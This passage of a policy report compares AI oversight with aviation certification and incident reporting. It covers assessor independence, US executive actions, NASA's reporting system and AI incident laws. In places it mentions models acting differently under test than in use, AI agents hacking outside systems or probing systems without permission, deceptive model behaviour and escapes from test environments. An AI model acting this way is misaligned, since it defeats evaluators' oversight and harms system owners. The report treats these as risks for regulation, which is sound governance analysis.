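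**Models may also behave differently in a test.** Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, and regulators took years to find out. A language model might learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to. *Certified Safe* says a model might behave well during training and destructively afterwards, and recommends that developers have measures to detect this. Testers can make their tests more like ordinary use or study the model's internal workings, but if they can't rule the problem out, a good result is weaker evidence of safety than a successful test flight.

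**Finally, a model can cause harm before anyone releases it.** An unfinished airliner poses little danger to people outside the factory, but a developer's staff can use an unreleased model to write software or carry out research, and a spy could steal it. An approval required only at release would not cover these risks. They are the best argument for the training approval in *Certified Safe* and for Amodei's November principles, although addressing them takes both beyond what the FAA does.

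Aviation certification is a better model for the process of certifying AI than for the standard of proof. Regulators could require developers to declare their tests in advance, give officials access to the evidence and report changes, but they could not honestly tell the public that a certified model was as safe as a certified airliner.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

An outside assessor would be more independent than the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA. But a developer that chose and paid its assessor could still reward a favourable report by hiring the assessor again.

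Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. In its framework, Anthropic proposes that an evaluator have no financial interest in the developer, see its unredacted risk reports and publish its own conclusions. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common industry fund could pay evaluators.

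Good evidence for random assignment comes from another industry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues tested it on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment tested these changes together, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

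Pollution auditors also took readings that someone else could check. Two competent assessors of a frontier model might disagree because they designed different tests, and it would be harder than in a pollution audit to prove that one of them had been too lenient. An AI regulator would probably need to repeat some assessments itself, which requires the expert staff that private assessors are supposed to save it from hiring.

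The government may not need private assessors. In a review of a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that there were only about five leading developers and that a government-run assessment could be faster. With so few developers, an AI agency might need to delegate less than the FAA does and could run the most important tests itself, if it could attract the necessary experts. Anthropic also says a government agency would ideally be able to do this work.

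Amodei now wants embedded evaluators in every frontier company. They would have roughly the same access as employees, so they could notice problems that a formal review misses. Anthropic has already begun working with some. But evaluators may find it harder to criticise staff they know well, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. A law would therefore need to grant evaluators access and protect that access after an unfavourable report.

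### Whether Anthropic is asking for rules that suit itself

Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Critics worry that a leading company could help write rules that it can easily meet and its competitors cannot.

This argument has some merit. California and New York already require Anthropic to publish a safety framework and reports on its models, so much of the proposed paperwork would cost it little extra. The company has also said it will spend substantial money promoting its proposals. Although the financial test protects start-ups, a growing company would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

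Other parts of the framework are harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic wants penalties to rise with a company's global revenue. It opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a federal regime at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. It also says that following federal rules should not protect a developer from liability under state law. A company trying mainly to shield itself would probably ask for the opposite. The November principles would also let the government stop Anthropic from training its next model.

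Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposed regulations on every frontier company, and says the ideas have had little support outside Anthropic. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had nevertheless called for mandatory national requirements in September. Its support weakens the argument that national rules would benefit only Anthropic, but it doesn't settle the question of regulatory capture, because two competitors can share an interest in rules that keep others out.

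Amodei, quoted by Stanton, argues that the rules should be compulsory because even if most companies act responsibly, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Aviation authorities require every manufacturer to certify its aircraft for much the same reason. This argument supports binding rules in general, but Congress would still have to decide whether Anthropic's thresholds and limits on the regulator are right.

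### What the United States has done

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony over concerns about a similar policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order concentrates on cybersecurity. The government is to work "collaboratively with the private sector" to protect information systems and American technology, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). In the signed version, the government asks developers for access to advanced models a month before release, rather than the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

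A month is very short by aviation standards. It may be enough to run a prepared set of tests on a finished model, but probably not to design new tests for an unexpected ability, or to make a developer fix a serious problem and then check the repair.

Participation in the government's reviews is voluntary, and three months after the order the administration had not published the framework for them. On 9 September an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and its allies wrote to Trump asking him to release it. Their letter, ARI (2026), argues that the government should develop the framework openly, and objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. The FAA publishes its rules while protecting manufacturers' designs. Some details of AI tests also have to stay secret, because a developer could train a model to pass the tests and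 a criminal could learn from them, but the public cannot judge a review without knowing what it covers and what happens when a model does badly.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and followed a run of AI safety failures, including OpenAI models hacking outside systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

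The accord described in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks for four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. Aircraft manufacturers also have internal checks and boards, and Boeing's did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. The independent audits are the most promising layer, but they are not backed by a public authority that can stop a release.

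Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance services and could gain from an accreditation requirement, but the question is still a good one. In aviation the FAA has that role, and even its supervision of Boeing's delegated staff failed over the 737 MAX. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", and Basu notes that the accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

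Congress has not passed a law requiring testing, and Stanton describes AI legislation as largely stalled. The Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026) published a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, dated the same day as the executive order. In the Senate, S. 3952 has a section on voluntary standards, methods for evaluating AI, testbeds and international cooperation. A future regulator could use voluntary standards instead of having to invent its own tests, but developers could ignore the standards.

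A mandatory test might not solve the problem either. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The FDA began with a similar weakness, but it could reject a drug within its 60 days. The institute points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools.

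The politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Their Senate leaders have promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate on safety. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so even a popular testing bill would need many Republican votes to survive one.

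### From national approval to international recognition

All these schemes are national. *Certified Safe* proposes an American regulator, and Anthropic wrote its framework mainly for the US government while inviting other countries to adapt it. If several countries did so separately, a developer might have to repeat the same tests in each, and a country without a regulator would get little protection.

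Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition with compatible standards, so that companies can comply more easily and regulators can learn from one another. Members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, and the coalition would admit other countries that met its standards. Like the IAIO, it would use access to technology as an incentive, but it would begin with allies, whereas ICAO has both the United States and China on its Council. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States also use its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. It wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on similar guidelines and technical means of verification.

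Countries could begin modestly by recognizing each other's test results. If a British institute tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, American officials could accept the measurements without adopting Britain's view of how much risk was tolerable. EASA and the FAA already have a similar arrangement for aircraft.

The countries would still need to confirm that they were discussing the same version of the model, with the same tools and safeguards, and that the testers had tried similarly hard to elicit dangerous behaviour. They would also need to trust each other's assessors and see enough of the evidence. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would publish their conclusions but withhold confidential details, so a foreign regulator might not have the information needed to check those conclusions.

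A country that accepts another's certification also accepts any mistakes in it, as foreign authorities did when they accepted the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. Those authorities could have re-examined the design themselves, but most governments do not have the staff or computing power to test a frontier AI model. A right to repeat the tests would be of little use to them unless they could share an institute that could run them.

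## How aviation collects reports without punishing the reporter

On 1 December 1974, heavy snow stopped landings at Washington's National Airport, and the captain of TWA flight 514 diverted to nearby Dulles. The aircraft was still 44 miles away when a controller cleared it for the approach. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once, although their chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that part of the route. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum on the way down, but the crew decided it no longer applied because they had been cleared. The Boeing 727 hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

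The crew had expected the controller to mention any altitude limit they needed to stay clear of the ground, but the controller had expected them to stay clear of the ground without being told. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the crew's descent as the probable cause, but it also faulted the FAA, which had known for several years that pilots and controllers were misunderstanding each other's terms.

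A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. They discovered the error after landing and reported it to a new internal programme, and United warned its own pilots. The warning did not reach other airlines because American aviation had no system for sharing such information between them. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that the FAA create one.

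### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975 and promised not to discipline most people who used it. Pilots and controllers were wary because the agency asking them to describe their mistakes could also suspend their licences. Reynard wrote *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* as director of the later system. The paper traces aviation reporting schemes back to the early 1940s. He thinks they produced less than people hoped mainly because contributors hesitated to confess to an authority that could punish them.

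The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA could not fine anyone or take away a licence, and its researchers wanted the data because they studied how people make mistakes in complicated systems. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it, with advice from a committee that includes representatives of the aviation community.

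The FAA also agreed not to ask NASA who had filed a report. In 2021 the FAA said that NASA had never breached the system's confidentiality.

### What happens to a report

NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (June 2026) printed an account from a private pilot who was accelerating for take-off when a pickup truck appeared on the runway. There was no room to stop, so the pilot lifted off over it. An airport employee had let the driver onto the runway to look for a hubcap. The aircraft and truck did not collide, so few people outside the airfield would probably have heard about the incident without the report.

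The reporter fills in a form, which almost everyone now files electronically. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the date on the strip, and two analysts read the report within five working days. They are drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.

NASA first checks for reports of crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. According to Reynard, NASA also tells the reporter when it does this.

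If an ordinary report describes a hazard that needs attention, the analysts remove the identifying details and alert an organisation that can act, such as an airport or an FAA office. They send alert bulletins for urgent hazards and "for your information" notices for less urgent ones. NASA discusses some of these hazards with the FAA and others in a monthly teleconference.

An analyst may also telephone the reporter, which is partly why the system is confidential rather than anonymous. The pilot in the runway incident could explain how the aircraft's raised nose hid the truck, a detail an anonymous note might have left out.

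NASA then returns the identification strip to the reporter and keeps no copy. The analysts delete the names of people and companies and anything else that could reveal who was involved. They combine reports of the same event into one record, and the reports they select for full analysis go into a public database. NASA destroys the originals, so it cannot later tell the FAA or a court who filed a report.

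One alert from 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the oval an aircraft flies while it waits for permission to continue. The high-altitude chart and the controllers' chart showed aircraft turning in different directions at Gipper, a radio beacon near the border of Michigan and Indiana. A pilot who followed the published chart could have turned into airspace that the controller thought was empty. The FAA learned of the discrepancy without anyone having to crash or break a rule. An FAA office confirmed it, told the control centre in Chicago and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

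NASA could not have ordered that correction. In *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, Connell, who was the director of ASRS, explains that the system does not monitor or demand corrective action, because taking sides could make people less willing to report. This protects NASA's neutrality, but it leaves the FAA and the airports free to ignore an alert.

### What the protection covers

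Reporters get two kinds of protection, which lawyers call use immunity and transactional immunity. Under use immunity, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against someone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. This has been a federal regulation since 1979. Under transactional immunity, the FAA will not impose a penalty for the event itself, even if it learns about the event from another source.

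The second protection has more conditions. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still formally find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of the following are true:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person lacks the competence or qualifications for the job.
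- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is the proof of the date.

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and flies into restricted airspace, and a controller notices on radar. The FAA can use the radar data to establish a violation, but a pilot who reported it within ten days and meets the other conditions faces no suspension or fine. A pilot who flew through the same airspace on purpose to save fuel could have their licence suspended even after filing a report, though the FAA could not use the report as evidence.

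Many violations fall between these two examples. The law firm Shackelford describes one that reached the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties. The NTSB upheld a finding that the pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, and the pilot got no waiver. A careless pilot therefore can't be sure that reporting will help, but loses little by filing a report.

The original waiver was broader. The FAA narrowed it in July 1979 after a dispute about whether reporters needed immunity from penalties at all. Reynard thinks the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He also thinks a reporting system might succeed without waiving penalties, but not if the authorities used the reports as evidence.

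### How many reports arrive

NASA received about 400 reports a month when the system began. It received 106,087 in 2023, and AIN (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. By April 2026, the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

Most of these reports now come through airlines. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a September 2025 filing about the paperwork the system creates, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100. These airlines run their own reporting programmes and send copies to NASA so that their staff don't have to report everything twice. Many reporters therefore have to trust their employer as well as NASA.

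Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each at that volume.

### Other ways of finding out what went wrong

ASRS receives only voluntary reports. Aviation authorities and airlines also use several other sources, each of which provides information that voluntary reports can miss.

| Source | What triggers it | Who receives the information first |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting, such as ASRS | Someone thinks an event is worth reporting | NASA or another trusted body |
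| Mandatory occurrence reporting | An event on a list set by law | The employer or the regulator |
| Airline flight-data programmes | A recorder shows something unusual, such as an approach that was too fast | The airline |
| Accident investigation | An accident or a serious incident | An investigation authority, such as the NTSB |

Mandatory reporting gives a regulator a fuller count of the events on the list, but people may write as little as they can because they have to report and may worry about how the regulator will use the information. Mandatory and voluntary reporting work well together. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Airspace Infringements* (2026), a study of aircraft that entered airspace without permission, drew on mandatory reports, which helped count 1,136 cases in 2025, and on more than 1,000 submissions from pilots, which helped explain the causes.

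Airlines' internal programmes can collect details that staff might not bother to send to a national system. In the United States, the FAA, the airline and usually a union agree on how to handle the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of these programmes at 262 operators. But *ASRS*, a NASA paper, warns that an airline may be tempted to bury a report that makes it look bad. Even when a programme works as intended for its own airline, as United's did in 1974, other airlines learn nothing from it unless that airline shares the information.

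In flight-data programmes, airlines routinely download data from their aircraft and look for events such as hard landings, so they can find these events without relying on anyone's honesty or memory. Many American airlines also pool this data, with identifying details removed, in an FAA-backed programme run by the research organisation MITRE. Analysts can see from the pooled data that crews at several airlines are descending too steeply towards the same runway, but they usually need a pilot's report to understand why.

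Accident investigators can learn much more, because they can study wreckage, obtain recordings and interview witnesses. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and investigators may not apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still do so in separate proceedings.

### How the law protects reporters outside the United States

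Annex 13 also protects the investigators' records, including cockpit voice recordings and witness statements. A state may release them for another purpose, such as a trial, only if the competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the investigation and future ones. Each state makes this judgement itself, so two states could reasonably decide the same case differently.

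Annex 19, which ICAO adopted in 2013 and later strengthened, covers the everyday reports filed before an accident happens. It requires states to have mandatory and voluntary reporting systems. States must protect voluntary reports from use in disciplinary, civil, administrative and criminal proceedings, and ICAO recommends that they protect mandatory reports too. The protection does not apply if the facts suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime, or if a court needs the information and the benefit of releasing it outweighs the harm.

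The European Union put similar principles into law with Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff must report listed events within 72 hours. They normally report to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. If the employer finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the report and, in principle, its final results within three months. An American pilot who reports to ASRS gets a receipt and may get a phone call, but has no comparable assurance that anyone will investigate.

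The regulation forbids employers to penalise staff for what they report. Governments may not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent violation that they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law takes precedence. Each country must also name a body that staff can complain to if their employer punishes them for reporting. ASRS protects people mainly by concealing their identity, while the EU also protects people whose employers know who they are.

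The regulation uses the term "just culture", which it defines as a culture that does not punish people for actions, omissions or decisions in line with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. This would protect a mechanic who did an inspection and honestly missed a crack. People often call such schemes "no-blame" reporting, but that term wrongly suggests that a mechanic could sign for an inspection he never did and avoid punishment by reporting it.

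"Just culture" also describes the American system better, because the FAA can still record violations and punish deliberate ones. The term does not specify who should decide which mistakes are honest. A pilots' union, an airline and a prosecutor may all support a just culture but disagree about whether a tired captain who skipped a checklist made an honest mistake.

### What the reports achieve

In its first three months, ASRS received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the bulletins, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a review of that period. Responses did not always lead to a fix, but they show that the alerts reached people who could make one. In April 2026 NASA issued 52 alerts from 9,881 reports, about one for every 190, compared with one for every 11 in the first three months. The airlines' bulk transfers probably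 explain part of the difference, since they include many routine events.

Reports have also influenced general rules. NASA says they contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. It says they also contributed to collision-warning equipment and to training that teaches crews to question one another's decisions. Other people and organisations worked on all of these, so it is hard to tell how much ASRS sped them up.

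No one has measured how many accidents ASRS has prevented, and NASA calls the number unknowable. Every American airline has had access to the system since 1976, so there is no comparison group. The case for it rests on examples like the Gipper charts and on its low cost. A single airliner crash costs far more than decades of processing reports, so ASRS would be worthwhile even if it prevented only a few crashes.

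Denmark provides better evidence that legal protection makes people report more. In 2001 it changed its law so that air traffic controllers had to report incidents, but could do so in confidence and, with a few exceptions, without punishment. In the first year they filed 980 reports, up from about 15 the year before. Some of this increase came from types of event that controllers had not previously reported. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other rose less sharply, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Denmark introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so the figures don't show how much either would have achieved alone.

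### What the reports cannot show

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, because it depends on two things at once:

reports = events × share of events that people report

Suppose 1,000 aircraft a year stray from their assigned altitude and crews report 10 per cent of these events, giving 100 reports. If the number of events falls to 750 but crews report 20 per cent of them, the number of reports rises by half, to 150, even though flying has become safer.

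NASA described the high number of reports it received in 2023 as a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. More flying or more mistakes could also have raised the number. AIN reported that when reports to a group of corporate and charter operators' programmes fell in 2025, the organisation behind the programmes cautioned that crews might simply be taking part less. An organisation that treats a rise as good news and a fall as a possible warning has no reason to discourage reporting, but it needs flight data or mandatory reports to find out whether safety has improved.

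NASA also does not verify the reports. A pilot may misremember an altitude, or blame a controller for the pilot's own mistake. Such errors matter more in a claim about why a crew made a bad decision than in a warning about a chart, which the FAA can check in minutes.

Prosecutors can damage a reporting system without intending to. In 1995 an Ansett New Zealand aircraft hit a hill near Palmerston North, killing four people. The police went to court to get the cockpit voice recording, which the accident investigators had used, and prosecutors later charged the captain with manslaughter. A jury acquitted him in 2001, and New Zealand has since restricted the use of such recordings. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 near-collision on a runway at Amsterdam, although nobody was hurt. Dutch controllers reportedly filed about half as many incident reports afterwards.

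Families of people who die in a crash may reasonably want a trial, and a complete ban on using investigators' evidence could protect someone who was grossly negligent. But a prosecution may also discourage controllers who read about it from reporting near misses, and nobody will know what went unreported.

### What an independent investigator adds

The NTSB's report on TWA 514 shows why investigators need to be independent. In 1975, Congress fully separated the board from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Later that year, in November, the board listed the FAA's inaction among the causes of the crash.

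The NTSB invites airlines, manufacturers and unions to help gather the facts, because they know the equipment best, but its own staff and members analyze the facts and decide the cause. It excludes lawyers and insurers from the investigation. The board publishes its evidence and makes recommendations. American law bars anyone from using the board's accident report as evidence in a claim for damages, although courts can admit the factual reports of individual investigators. People who call for an AI investigation board usually want something like this.

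Like NASA, the NTSB cannot make anyone follow its advice. After the January 2025 helicopter collision near Washington, its investigators searched existing records of traffic around National Airport. They found more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within about a nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet between them vertically. In 85 cases they were much closer. TWA 514 crashed because a warning stayed inside one company, whereas the FAA already had the data showing the danger in Washington and had not acted on the pattern.

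The weakness may go beyond one airport. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general found the FAA "lacks an integrated approach" to analysing data on aircraft and vehicles that enter runways without permission. The agency mostly used the data to study individual airports.

The NTSB spent a year investigating the Washington collision and made 50 recommendations. When Congress took up the ALERT Act in response, NTSB officials objected that the bill fell short of those recommendations. Among other things, they wanted aircraft that must broadcast their position to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts and audibly warns the crew.

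## Incident reporting rules for AI compared with aviation's

Researchers began keeping AI incident records modeled on aviation's several years before any government required AI companies to report accidents. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects reports of harm involving AI. Its founder, Sean McGregor, pointed to aviation as an industry that records its failures so that it doesn't repeat them. Later proposals would adopt more of aviation's system, including confidential reporting, reports of near misses and independent investigators.

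The EU and three American states have passed laws that copy only part of aviation's incident reporting system. Companies must tell a government about serious harm, but they get far less protection for doing so than NASA and the FAA give pilots.

### From public databases to confidential reports

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, and editors filter the submissions before publishing them. The OECD has run an AI Incidents Monitor since 2023, which searches the news for similar events. Both depend largely on harm that has already become public. Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting in nine safety-critical American industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They consider independent databases a good first step, but found that they often lack the information people need to learn from an incident. For example, a newspaper can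 report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without knowing which safeguard failed.

Several proposals would therefore use reports from people inside the companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned, cites NASA's ASRS as an example of confidential reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other industries to propose combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports.

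Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt that it would suit AI. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part in a close copy, also run by NASA. AI developers may be even more reluctant, because they compete over technical details that an investigator would need. Unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost none. An AI incident may also involve a model's developer, another company whose product uses the model, and a customer such as a hospital, each of which has only part of the evidence.

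Near misses interest researchers because they are numerous. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that near-miss reports be compulsory and that the rules cover incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of a model.

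Other authors want an equivalent of the NTSB. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability and create independent investigation authorities. Kara would require independent investigations only for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes combining investigation with regulation. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model did not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model could not help a technically skilled person without cybersecurity training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody, and the developer would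 have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then examine the model and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

This would define a near miss more precisely than most proposals do. But the definition would depend on how well the developer had written its case, because an event involving a danger the case left out might not count. Ortega modelled the agency's powers partly on NTSB investigations and FAA rule-making, which the United States assigns to separate agencies. An agency with both powers could act on its findings, but it might be slow to find fault with its earlier decisions.

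### What companies have agreed among themselves

AI companies can share some information without a new law. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, examined industry safety groups in aviation and nuclear power and used the lessons to make recommendations for AI consortia and national regulators. They infer that the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium set up by leading AI developers, could improve safety by drawing on its members' expertise and resources. They also think voluntary initiatives deserve more scrutiny as governments come to rely on them.

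In the United States, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions to study accident data and agree on safety improvements. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* suggests a similar group for AI. American nuclear power operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects and rates their plants, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't inspect its members, so it is less able than the nuclear institute to find out what they don't report.

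In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a pilot among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements, but outsiders have little way to check. Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how exactly the agreement is being used.

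The Forum would keep reports of most near misses in voluntary channels like this one. It argues that broad mandatory rules could overwhelm officials with minor reports, and that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. Both concerns are reasonable, though the Forum's members would also benefit from fewer duties.

A more direct copy of ASRS, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), appeared in August 2026 in a draft by the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a model for collecting confidential reports of security incidents and near misses. Members would report when, for example, an AI system broke into someone else's computers or kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that it had no permission.

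Under the proposal reported in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. They would also preserve records of the AI agent's actions, which an Nvidia executive compared to an aircraft's flight recorder. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend controls.

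The draft has no formal safe harbour to protect companies that report from legal consequences, and no counterpart to NASA. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official who once reported his own airspace violation to ASRS, points out in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that participating organisations would run SAFE and governments could only observe. He wants individual reports to stay confidential but the lessons to be public by default. Otherwise, developers outside the alliance could keep making mistakes that its members already understood. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the alliance's listed members, so SAFE might also miss many of the most important incidents.

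### What the laws require

The EU and the three states make some reports compulsory. The table gives the main terms as of December 2026.

| Law | Reporting duty starts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
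| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | August 2026 in the original Act | Usually 15 days, less for the worst incidents | National market surveillance authority | Set by each member state |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
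| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, though less certain | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of general-purpose models must report such incidents if their models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

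A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. A developer that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The EU's aviation rules similarly require reports in stages, because a company rarely knows the cause of an incident in its first few days.

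The code lists the theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover. The Commission has also said that serious incidents include such breaches, but this guidance is not binding (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, or as safety components in certain products. Their providers must report an incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and within ten if someone dies. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the problem of applying one threshold for "serious" consistently across so many uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until those requirements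 apply, the reporting duty has little practical effect.

The state laws cover a narrower set of events. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four main kinds of "critical safety incident":

- certain unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deceptive behaviour by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk

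A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's definition is almost the same, and even the theft of a model's weights counts there only if it leads to death or injury. Only the last item on the list clearly covers a near miss. According to Fischer and Presta, no case of an AI system breaking out of its test environment had clearly met the states' definition by late November 2026.

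New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

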